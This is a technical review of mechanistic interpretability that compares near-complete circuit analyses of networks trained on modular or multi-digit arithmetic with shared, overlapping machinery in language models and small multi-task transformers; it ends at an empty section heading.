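# Dedicated circuits in single-task networks and shared machinery in broadly trained models

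## What a circuit is and what its boundary claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the algorithms that trained neural networks use to compute their outputs. Researchers usually explain a behaviour by identifying a circuit, a small part of the network thought to produce it. Some networks learn a single narrow task from scratch, such as addition modulo a prime number, and researchers have reverse-engineered several of these *single-task networks* almost completely. A *broadly trained model*, such as a language model pretrained on varied text, does thousands of things with one set of weights. People speak of "the circuit for addition" in both cases, but it is much less clear that a language model contains such a circuit, with a boundary separating it from the rest of the network.

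### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one, a vector called the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model learned for that token, and every layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

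Attention heads and MLP blocks write to the residual stream, the vector the model keeps for each token. In this report, "component" means a single head or a whole MLP block. An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the streams of earlier tokens and adding to the stream of the current one. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time and passes the vector through a row of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers use heavily, has 12 layers of 12 heads each.

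Because components add their outputs together, an experimenter can delete one term from the sum and see what changes. But the architecture doesn't separate tasks, since any component can read what any earlier component wrote. Each head works in a small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to separate subspaces and never interact, but the architecture doesn't require this. Any boundary between tasks must therefore come from training, and researchers have to look for it by experiment.

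### Circuits, and how researchers find them

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition for language models. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the terms of its computation (heads, neurons, embeddings) and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) represents the circuit as a mask with one digit per node, which is 1 if the node matters causally for the task and 0 if it does not. The mask makes the boundary explicit, but a node inside the boundary for one task may also be inside it for many others.

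*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a toy example small enough to show the main techniques. A hypothetical model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", and only two components matter. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize".

Ablation removes a unit's contribution. Setting the head's output to zero removes "Prize" from the top of the list. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later units may rely on the head's average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeroing and switched to mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts.

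Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on a second, "corrupted" prompt, here two random words, and copies activations from one run into the other. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run (noising) shows which components are necessary for the behaviour. In the toy model, these are the head, the neuron and the embedding of "Peace". Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run (denoising) shows which components are sufficient to restore the behaviour. It finds only the neuron, because the head and "Peace" form an AND gate, and restoring just one of them has no effect. In an OR gate, where either of two units is sufficient, denoising finds both and noising finds neither, because the unit left intact still produces the behaviour.

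Patching every unit separately takes one run of the model per unit. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut that estimates all the patches at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a unit with activation A, the estimate is

effect ≈ (A on the clean prompt − A on the corrupted prompt) · (gradient of the output metric with respect to A).

Nanda takes the gradient on the corrupted run, and some later versions take it on the clean run. Both treat the model as linear around the point where they take the gradient, which can give wrong estimates. Suppose, with invented figures, that the toy's head writes h = 1 for "Nobel" and its embedding contributes e = 1 for "Peace", with 0 otherwise. The neuron outputs max(0, h + e − 1.5), and the logit of "Prize" is ten times that. On the clean prompt the logit is 5. Noising the head brings it to 0, a loss of 5, but the clean-run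 gradient is 10, so attribution patching predicts a loss of 10. On the corrupted prompt the neuron is off and the gradient is zero, so the estimate for head and embedding together is also zero, although restoring both would add 5.

Real models show both kinds of error. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports only a weak correlation between estimated and true patching effects (R² = 0.27), with the estimates about twice the true size. In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues identified two classes of failure in which the method misses components that matter. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a common repair, which averages the gradient along a path between the corrupted and the clean input so that a locally flat spot distorts the estimate less. The method is attractive because it is fast. Nanda estimates a speedup of roughly 30,000 times when patching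 every head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. He recommends using the method to generate hypotheses and then checking them with slower experiments.

### Needed, sufficient, exclusive

The statement "this is the circuit for task T" combines three claims. Write M for the whole model, C for the circuit, and F_T for performance on T. *Necessity* is the claim that T fails without C, so F_T(M without C) drops to the level of a fully ablated model. *Sufficiency* is the claim that C can do T alone, so F_T(C), measured with everything outside C ablated, is close to F_T(M). *Exclusivity* is the claim that C is specific to T, so F_U(M without C) stays close to F_U(M) for any unrelated task U.

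Researchers routinely test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns the idea that language models implement their abilities in small subnetworks into three formal tests: the circuit should match the model's performance, removing it should eliminate the ability, and it should contain no redundant edges. Of the published circuits it examined, the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, passed two of the three tests in their idealized form. None of the tests checks whether the circuit serves only that task, so a circuit could pass all three even if its edges were also indispensable to many other tasks.

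Even the two familiar claims are hard to establish in a language model, as the study by Wang and colleagues shows. They studied indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". They found 26 heads that carry out a simple procedure. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. They measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averages 3.56 in the full model. Ablating every head outside the circuit leaves 87% of that difference.

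When Wang and colleagues tested necessity by knocking out all the name mover heads, which write the answer, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads that do not normally do this work took over. Such backups are OR gates, and a circuit without them can look sufficient while leaving out part of what the model would use. So the group added a completeness test, which checks whether the circuit and the full model still perform alike after the same heads are removed from both. The gaps between the two were small when heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst choice found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A smaller version of the circuit with no backup heads was about as faithful as the full circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes more generally that many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, so a good score does not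 by itself identify one boundary.

Some heads in the same model consistently push against the right answer. Do they belong to the circuit? Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, answer by splitting the measure. Both halves start from the fraction of the model's performance that a circuit recovers,

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. One score rewards a high f across many circuit sizes, which favours helpful units only. The other rewards an f close to 1, which favours any unit with a strong effect, harmful ones included. The two scores can put the line in different places, and the choice depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

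The task is partly the experimenter's choice. Mueller and colleagues note that the corrupted prompt largely defines it. If one name is swapped for a random name, the model's task becomes choosing the right name over a random one. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find the components that distinguish the two people but miss those that recognise that the answer is a country. Wang and colleagues computed their averages over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, which preserved grammatical information outside the circuit. They also left every MLP block active, and the model can't do the task at all when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only alongside a good deal of general machinery, which the design of the experiment had already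 placed outside the circuit's boundary.

### Why exclusivity needs its own test

In a single-task network, exclusivity is almost automatic. A network trained only on addition modulo a prime has no other task for its units to serve. Some units may be idle or left over from an earlier stage of training, and the network may have several mechanisms for computing the same sum, but any unit that does useful work contributes to addition. The researcher can also study every input the network will ever receive, which leaves no behaviour unexamined.

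None of this carries over to a broadly trained model. Showing that 26 heads are needed for indirect objects doesn't show whether they are also needed for translation or for closing brackets. To find out, someone has to remove the heads and run the other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) did this for six tasks and found that neurons were specific to their task but whole components were not.

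The size of a circuit's units matters partly because of superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) defines this as the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". Suppose a layer has two dimensions and must hold three features. It can represent them as directions 120 degrees apart. Reading along one direction gives 1 when its own feature is present and −½ when one of the others is, and a nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero removes the interference. This works as long as the features are sparse, meaning that two of them rarely occur together. Ablating one dimension damages at least two of the features, even if they serve unrelated tasks. Two tasks can therefore share a neuron without sharing a computation, so overlap between circuits made of neurons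 or larger units is ambiguous.

### Reusable parts, or circuits on top of one another

Researchers have drawn two different expectations from this. The optimistic one is that broad training builds reusable parts. Many kinds of text pose the same small sub-problems, such as finding an earlier occurrence of the current word, and a network with limited capacity does better to solve each once. Circuits would then overlap heavily but still be intelligible as different combinations of shared parts. The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small provides some direct evidence for this. It contains induction heads, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had already described in small attention-only models. After seeing A followed by B, these heads predict B when A appears again. In the indirect object circuit they have a new role, and their output signals that a name is repeated and where it first appeared.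 Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads do this. They also took the finding as a warning, because knowing a head's usual function had not been enough to predict its use here.

On the pessimistic view, a circuit found on a narrow set of prompts in a broad model is misleading because other circuits overlap with it. Christopher Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued for this view in a forum discussion in early 2023. Olah said that real language models seem to use superposition extensively, so a wider range of prompts may activate overlapping features and circuits that the narrow study never saw. In Anthropic's early days, Olah studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and quickly found interesting patterns. On the full training distribution this explanation no longer held, because the components were doing other things,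 "often primarily doing other things". Olah leaned towards training a toy model on the narrow task instead. A toy model may teach researchers little about large models, but what they learn about it is more likely to be true, and its limits are clear.

Olah described the arithmetic study as very casual, and it is a recollection with no published data behind it. In the same discussion, Olah defended induction heads as primarily induction heads, based on an informal look at their behaviour on random text, and added that interference from other circuits should be mild when a unit has one dominant function. The general worry has lasted, however, and *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls interference between features stored in the same weights a central issue for anyone who wants to move from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to reasoning about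 its circuits in general.

The indirect object study includes a small test on prompts slightly different from the originals. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a circuit that relies on detecting duplicates should do worse if both names occur twice, so they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They had therefore used the circuit to predict behavior on new prompts, but some heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis does not cover.

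Each expectation could be right for some units, and experiments can distinguish them. If a head appears in two circuits because it is a reusable part, it should do the same job in both, and an explanation of it based on one task should also apply to the other. If two circuits just happen to use the same head, its jobs in them should be unrelated, and describing the head in finer units should show the two tasks using different ones.

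## What a network trained on a single task contains

Addition modulo a prime number p is the best-studied task of this kind. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. Clock arithmetic works the same way with 12 in place of p, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get the unseen pairs right, a delayed generalisation called grokking. The group then worked out the network's algorithm from its trained weights.

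### The Fourier mechanism

The network represents each number as a point on a circle. Take a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The number a sits at the angle wa. Adding p to a takes the point round the circle a whole number of times and back to where it started, so numbers with the same remainder share a point. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, which the network does in four steps:

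1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), for a handful of frequencies.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these values and combine the products into the cosine and sine of the summed angle: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed in the weights, so this step is just a weighted sum.
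4. The output weights also add up the scores from the different frequencies, and the total is the logit of c.

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so each score peaks at 1 when c is the right answer. Take p = 7, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 5, where the answer is 1. The cosine and sine are −0.90 and 0.43 for a, and −0.22 and −0.97 for b. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78, which are the coordinates of the number 1 on this circle. The candidate c = 1 therefore scores 1, but its neighbours 0 and 2 still score 0.62. Adding more frequencies widens the gap:

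| Distance of c from the right answer | k = 1 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

With p = 113, a single frequency is much worse at separating the candidates. At frequency 14, a wrong answer 8 places away scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. An answer 16 places away scores above 0.96 at both frequencies, but frequency 52 gives it a clearly negative score.

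### How much of the network the mechanism explains

The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed relies on five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights from the MLP neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, with a remainder below 0.55% of the total size. The predicted cosines and sines of w(a+b) explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the MLP's activity along these directions. A sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) explains 95% of the variance in the logits, over every input pair and every candidate answer.

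The fit extends to single neurons. For 433 of the 512, a simple polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance. When the group replaced the activations of all 433 with these polynomials, accuracy did not change and the loss rose by only 3%. (The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer, so lower is better.)

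Ablations then tested whether the mechanism is necessary and sufficient. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's activity cut the loss in half, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Deleting only those directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess among 113 answers. The rest of the MLP's activity is therefore mostly noise that slightly harms the network. This is a much more complete explanation than the indirect object circuit gives for GPT-2 small.

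Four more networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, learned the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. A description of the algorithm in one network therefore applies to the others, but a list of its frequencies or neurons does not.

### Clock and pizza

Other networks reach perfect accuracy on the same task in ways that look different inside. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, gave the name "clock" to the mechanism above and described a second one, "pizza", in transformers whose attention is fixed to be uniform. Such a network can't use attention to multiply its inputs. It can only average the two embeddings, which gives the midpoint between two points on the circle:

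midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The midpoint lies along half the summed angle, or exactly opposite it if the factor in front is negative. The MLP can fix both problems with absolute values, which are easy to build from its neurons, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting scores differ from the clock's by one factor:

- clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

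The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable when a and b are nearly opposite each other. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. When p is odd, no two points are exactly opposite, but the signal can still be weak. In the example with p = 7, the factor is 0.62 for the pair 3 and 5 but only 0.22 for the pair 3 and 6.

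A pizza network makes up for this by running several imperfect copies of its algorithm on different circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network trained modulo 59, its accuracy was 33%. Its accuracy rose to 91% with three circles and 100% with six. A clock network needed only three circles to reach 100%. On a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the pizza network's logits, and the clock formula explained 75%.

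The architecture influences which mechanism appears. When the group varied the mix of uniform and learned attention, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the learned share grew. Wider networks switched at a higher learned share. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had clearly circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which the group did not analyse in detail. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, found no clean circle in a transformer of about 12,000 parameters fine-tuned on arithmetic with moduli up to 10. The near-complete dissections therefore describe particular trained networks, and another network trained on the same task may work differently.

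Some researchers doubt that clock and pizza are two different algorithms. For *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's group had trained, and looked at all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, the shape that comes from adding two points on a circle. They concluded that the clock does not arise naturally. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the finding by Nanda and colleagues that two of the four heads in their network multiply sines and cosines, but it does not affect the evidence about the final logits.

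McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a common description in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. Under the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a number's remainders modulo 7 and 13 leave only one possible remainder modulo 91. In their account, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network outputs the candidate that all the frequencies support. A prime modulus has no smaller factors other than 1, so the sets are only approximate. On this view, clock and pizza are two ways to implement one algorithm, and whether a researcher counts one mechanism or two depends on the level of description.

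The choice of mathematical description matters for multiplication too. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines networks that multiply modulo a prime, which earlier work had found hard to interpret because their weights seemed to use every frequency. Only a few frequencies appear when the numbers are ordered by their exponents as powers of a fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, every nonzero number is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁶, which is 1. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, and the network does this on a circle. In the ordinary order, the same mechanism looks spread over all frequencies, with no clear boundary.

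### Majority voting over frequencies

A more recent account explains how hundreds of neurons, each of them unreliable, produce a correct answer together. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained networks with one layer of 512 neurons and no attention to add modulo 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency and one phase φ, which is the position on the circle where its input weights peak. The neurons together covered all 11 possible frequencies, and within each frequency their phases were spread evenly. For an idealised version in which neurons square their inputs, a neuron's contribution to the logit of c is proportional to

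cos²(w(a−b)/2) · [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2cos(wc+2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c)+4φ)].

The first term in the brackets is the useful signal and does not depend on the phase. The other two are errors that do depend on it, so they cancel when neurons with evenly spread phases are added up. He and colleagues call this majority voting. Summing over all frequencies then gives, up to a constant factor,

logit of c = −1 + p/2 (if c = a+b) + p/4 (if c = 2a) + p/4 (if c = 2b), all modulo p.

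For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the right answer, 8, gets a score of 10.5, the wrong answers 6 and 10 get 4.75 each, and every other candidate gets −1. The scores for 6 and 10 are higher than the other wrong answers' because of the squared factor in front, the same weakness that the pizza algorithm has with distant pairs. These scores never exceed the right answer's, and training can widen the gap as much as needed by scaling up the weights.

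The proof covers the idealised network, but the trained one behaves much like it. The trained network's neurons output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the group replaced this function with squaring after training, but fell to 4% with cubing. This is expected if the mechanism needs a function that treats positive and negative inputs alike.

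Nanda's network used five of 56 frequencies, while this one used all 11. McCracken and colleagues found that one-layer networks without a learned embedding use every frequency, and that adding an embedding or more layers reduces the number to roughly the logarithm of p.

### Multi-digit addition

Ordinary addition poses a different problem because it requires carrying. A transformer writes its answer from left to right, so it must work out the carries from the right-hand columns before it writes the first digit.

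In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) analyzed a one-layer transformer with three heads that adds five-digit numbers. The model handles each answer digit in a largely separate stream. For the thousands digit, one head adds the two thousands digits and ignores any carry. Another head checks whether the hundreds digits produce a carry or sum to exactly 9, and the remaining head checks the tens digits for a carry. The MLP combines the three results. Ablating the digit-adding head raised the loss on questions without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

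Each stream uses only the two columns to its right, so Quirke and Barez predicted that the network would fail when a carry had to travel further, and they confirmed this on sums such as 445 + 555. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found a similar split in two-layer models, where the first layer mostly adds digits and the second handles the carries.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, asked whether separately trained networks arrive at the same solution. They gave their models more layers and extra training examples with long carries. Of 46 models, 16 did only addition, and 13 of these made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions, on numbers of 5 to 13 digits. The algorithm the group derived from these models has three sub-tasks:

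- Add the two digits in a column and drop any carry.
- Label the column 1 if it certainly produces a carry (a sum of 10 or more), 0 if it certainly doesn't (8 or less), and U for uncertain if the digits sum to 9.
- Resolve each U by taking the label of the next column to the right, repeating this as often as necessary.

In 555 + 448, the labels from left to right are U, U and 1. Both uncertain columns resolve to 1, so the answer starts with 1, the two columns that sum to 9 each give the digit 0, and the result is 1003.

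An automated search found all of these sub-tasks, in a valid order, in all 27 accurate models that could add, of which 13 only add and 14 also subtract. Different attention heads performed the same sub-task in different models, and sometimes two heads split one sub-task. Some models also computed a simpler carry signal that the algorithm doesn't need. Four accurate six-digit models with the same architecture used between 28 and 35 attention heads, counting a head once for each token position where it matters. Redundancy grew with the number of digits.

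The group searched for sub-tasks it had already defined, so the results show that these are present but don't rule out others. The more detailed causal tests covered only four models, two of them addition-only, but they confirmed the carry resolution, the part earlier work had left open.

### Where the mechanism ends

Defining the circuit as a set of whole components is almost useless in these networks. The modular addition transformer has four attention heads and one MLP block, and the mechanism uses all five. Two heads multiply sines and cosines, and the other two only amplify the embedding. The mechanism can be separated from the rest of the network only in finer units, such as the ten directions in the MLP's activity.

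The parts of the network outside that edge are mostly left over from training. Nanda and colleagues tracked the network's performance with only the five frequencies and with everything except them. The Fourier mechanism formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the network still relied partly on memorised answers. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then removed most of the memorisation, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only at that stage. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesises that the only two families of circuits that matter for the loss in this task are memorising and generalising circuits, both of which serve modular addition.

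In a network trained on multi-digit addition, most nodes outside the circuit are idle. Quirke and colleagues divided a five-digit model into 152 nodes, each consisting of one component at one token position. Keeping the 48 nodes in their map of the circuit and replacing the rest with averages preserved 94% of the accuracy, while keeping a random set of 48 preserved none. A harsher ablation, which gave the other nodes their values from different questions, preserved only 62%, so the map's boundary is not exact. Redundant nodes, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small, also make it hard to decide which nodes belong to the circuit.

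The number of circuits is open to interpretation. Nanda and colleagues describe modular addition as "solved with a single circuit", whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count one circuit per frequency. This disagreement does not affect the outer boundary of the mechanism as a whole. Because the network has only one task, researchers who work out how it adds have also found that boundary, and can classify whatever is left as noise, memorisation or unused capacity.

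## Small networks trained on several tasks at once

A network trained on two tasks can still be small enough to inspect, and a unit in it can be useful without serving the first task. If the network uses separate units for each task, the boundaries found in single-task networks might persist under broader training. Researchers can examine whether any shared units perform the same function in both tasks.

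### Mixtures of modular operations

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97. Each input contained two numbers and a symbol for the operation, so one network could learn several operations. They first trained a separate network for each operation. Addition and subtraction produced embeddings with a few strong frequencies, while multiplication used all frequencies about equally. A clock on the exponents produces this even spread when the numbers are in their ordinary order.

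The group then moved parts of a trained network into a new one, froze them, and trained the rest on another operation. A frozen addition embedding sped up learning subtraction, and a subtraction embedding helped with addition, but addition and multiplication embeddings each hindered learning the other operation. Frozen attention and MLP weights from an addition network did speed up learning multiplication, and the reverse also worked, as long as the new network could learn its own embedding and output weights. This makes sense if the network multiplies by adding exponents. Once a new embedding places the numbers on a circle in the order of their exponents, weights that add angles will multiply the numbers. The two tasks could then share an algorithm even though they need incompatible representations of the numbers.

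A failed transfer doesn't show that two operations use different algorithms, because the frozen middle of a subtraction network didn't even support subtraction when the embedding had to be relearned. Transfer also didn't extend far beyond the original operation. With a frozen addition embedding, networks learned 2a + b from 30% of the possible pairs, while networks trained from scratch needed 50%. But every frozen part that the group tried prevented generalisation on a³ + ab, which took 90% of the pairs to learn from scratch.

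Furuta and colleagues trained one network on addition, subtraction and multiplication together. It learned all three, but it needed more than the 30% of number pairs that had been enough for each operation alone. Multiplication improved more slowly than the other two. The network's embedding combined the strong frequencies of addition with the all-frequency pattern of multiplication. Addition and subtraction had produced different logit patterns in separate networks, but they produced the same pattern in this one. Some of this sharing was unavoidable, because the network uses the same embedding for a number in every operation. The analysis adds up the strength of each frequency over a whole matrix, so it can't show whether the same neurons process a given frequency for every task.

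Other mixtures made learning easier. A network trained only on a² + ab + b² needs 80% of the pairs to generalise, but 30% was enough when the network also trained on a² + b² and (a + b)². The hard polynomial is half the sum of the two easy ones, so a network that computes both could combine them, although the group did not establish that the network does this. Adding (a + b)³ to a³ + ab also raised accuracy on the harder task, but accuracy levelled off below 100%.

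### One trunk, several outputs

In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) removed the operation symbol from the input, so two-layer transformers with about 300,000 parameters received only two numbers. Their shared layers, called the trunk, fed a separate output matrix for each task, so the network had to compute both a + b and a × b modulo 97 for every input. Some networks had a third output for a² + b².

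Learning two tasks took much longer than learning one. At the strongest weight decay, single-task networks generalised after 2,000 to 3,700 training steps and two-task networks after 9,700 to 16,100. Xu reports that multiplication consistently comes first, then the sum of squares, then addition. The data support only the claim that multiplication comes first. In the three-task networks, it came first or tied for first in 14 of 15 runs, but the full order held in only 6. In the two-task networks, multiplication led by an average of 67 to 200 steps at four of the five weight decay settings and trailed at the fifth, but runs that differed only in their random seed varied by far more.

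Xu concludes from the shared timing and a shared change in the attention weights that the tasks do not need separate circuits. But two separate circuits could also produce simultaneous jumps in accuracy. In Nanda and colleagues' addition network, weight decay triggered the jump by removing memorised answers. In Xu's network, weight decay acts on the whole trunk, so it could reveal two finished circuits at about the same time.

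The trained networks were very fragile. When Xu kept only the larger half of the changes that training had made to the weights, accuracy fell to chance, about 1%, even though that half accounted for 99.3% of the changes' total squared size. Scaling all the changes up or down by 5% had the same effect. Xu interprets this as a sign that several algorithms overlap in the same parameters. However, pruning by size ignores which task a weight serves. A network with separate weights for each task would also fail in this way if each task needed precise weights.

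Xu also compared the output matrices by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for matrices that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the three-task networks, every pair scored between −0.01 and 0.008, and Xu takes this as confirmation that the tasks learn separate readout directions. But each matrix has 97 × 128 = 12,416 entries, and two matrices of that size filled with unrelated random numbers have a typical cosine of

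1/√12,416 ≈ 0.009.

The trained matrices are therefore about as similar as two random ones, and their cosine was already near zero before training. Two outputs can also have a low cosine while reading the same part of the trunk. For example, if both read the same two directions, but one arranges the answers around a circle in ordinary order and the other in the order of their exponents, their cosine can't exceed about 0.10.

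Some separation at the end of the trunk is inevitable in this design, because the network must supply both answers at once and a + b does not determine a × b. The open question is whether the tasks share work before that point. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, a companion paper, Xu tested this more directly on three-task networks of up to 2.2 million parameters. For each task, Xu found the directions of weight change to which its loss was most sensitive, and removed ten of them from the trained weights. Removing the addition directions cost 10 to 35 percentage points of accuracy on addition and less than 1% on the other tasks. Xu summarises such results in a selectivity index:

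(damage to the task itself − average damage to the others) / (damage to the task itself + average damage to the others).

The index exceeded 0.96 in all 15 combinations of model size and weight decay, but an output matrix affects only its own task's loss, so any ablation that includes it will look selective. For the interior of the trunk, Xu gives an index of 0.65 to 0.88, meaning the other tasks suffered 6% to 21% as much damage as the target. The average overlap between the tasks' sensitive subspaces was at most 0.12. This is evidence that the three computations are largely separate in the trunk, and it is much better evidence than the cosines.

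The separation disappears when the network is described by how its weights moved during training. Three to five directions of movement were usually enough to rebuild a network with over 95% of the original accuracy, and removing any one of the first three ruined performance on all three tasks. This is expected for the first direction, which covers 90% to 97% of the movement, because removing it undoes most of the training. The failures after removing the second or third are more informative because those directions cover much less of the movement. Xu found no weight matrix dedicated to a single task, even though the tasks depended on different directions.

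### Adding and subtracting with the same nodes

Multi-digit arithmetic is a clearer case of reuse. Quirke and colleagues trained 46 small transformers, half of which learned both addition and subtraction, with a symbol in the question indicating which to perform. Subtraction can follow nearly the same procedure as addition, with borrows instead of carries. A column needs to borrow if its upper digit is smaller than its lower digit, and doesn't if it is larger. If the digits are equal, it depends on whether the column to the right borrows. When the answer is negative, the network must also subtract the first number from the second.

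For 14 of these models, the group copied the weights of an accurate addition model into part of a larger network and then trained it on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. They counted the nodes that one such model used:

| Type of question | Of 48 inserted nodes | Of 48 other nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 42 | 19 |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 40 | 30 |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 29 | 24 |

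At least 34 of the inserted nodes were therefore used in both addition and subtraction with a positive answer. A node that had originally added two digits typically learned to subtract them in both orders as well. Given 3 and 7, such a node gives 0 for the sum, 6 for 3 − 7 and 4 for 7 − 3, dropping carries and borrows. Nodes that had handled carries also learned to handle borrows.

Some nodes served both addition and subtraction even in models trained from scratch, where no addition circuit had been copied in to encourage reuse. Models that started with a copied addition circuit changed it as they reused it for subtraction. When Quirke and colleagues restored the circuit's original weights every 100 steps, the models became less accurate.

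In a six-digit model, the group compared the directions that shared nodes used to represent information. The two kinds of subtraction represented a borrow along almost the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.9. Addition represented a carry along a mostly different direction, with a cosine of about 0.21. All three operations shared the last stage, which combines a digit with its carry or borrow. When the group replaced the full activation state that selects the operation, the model answered subtraction questions with the correct addition digit 96% of the time. No single direction was enough to switch the operation. These measurements come from one model, but they show how tasks can share components and still represent some information separately.

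The subtraction circuit was hard to map completely. Keeping only the nodes on the group's map preserved 89% of the six-digit model's accuracy on addition, but only about 50% on subtraction with a positive answer and 37% with a negative one. The map had missed about ten attention heads that deliver the borrow. Several of them do the same work, so removing one at a time had little effect. Restoring the missing heads raised both subtraction figures to at least 94%.

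### Recurrent networks with many tasks

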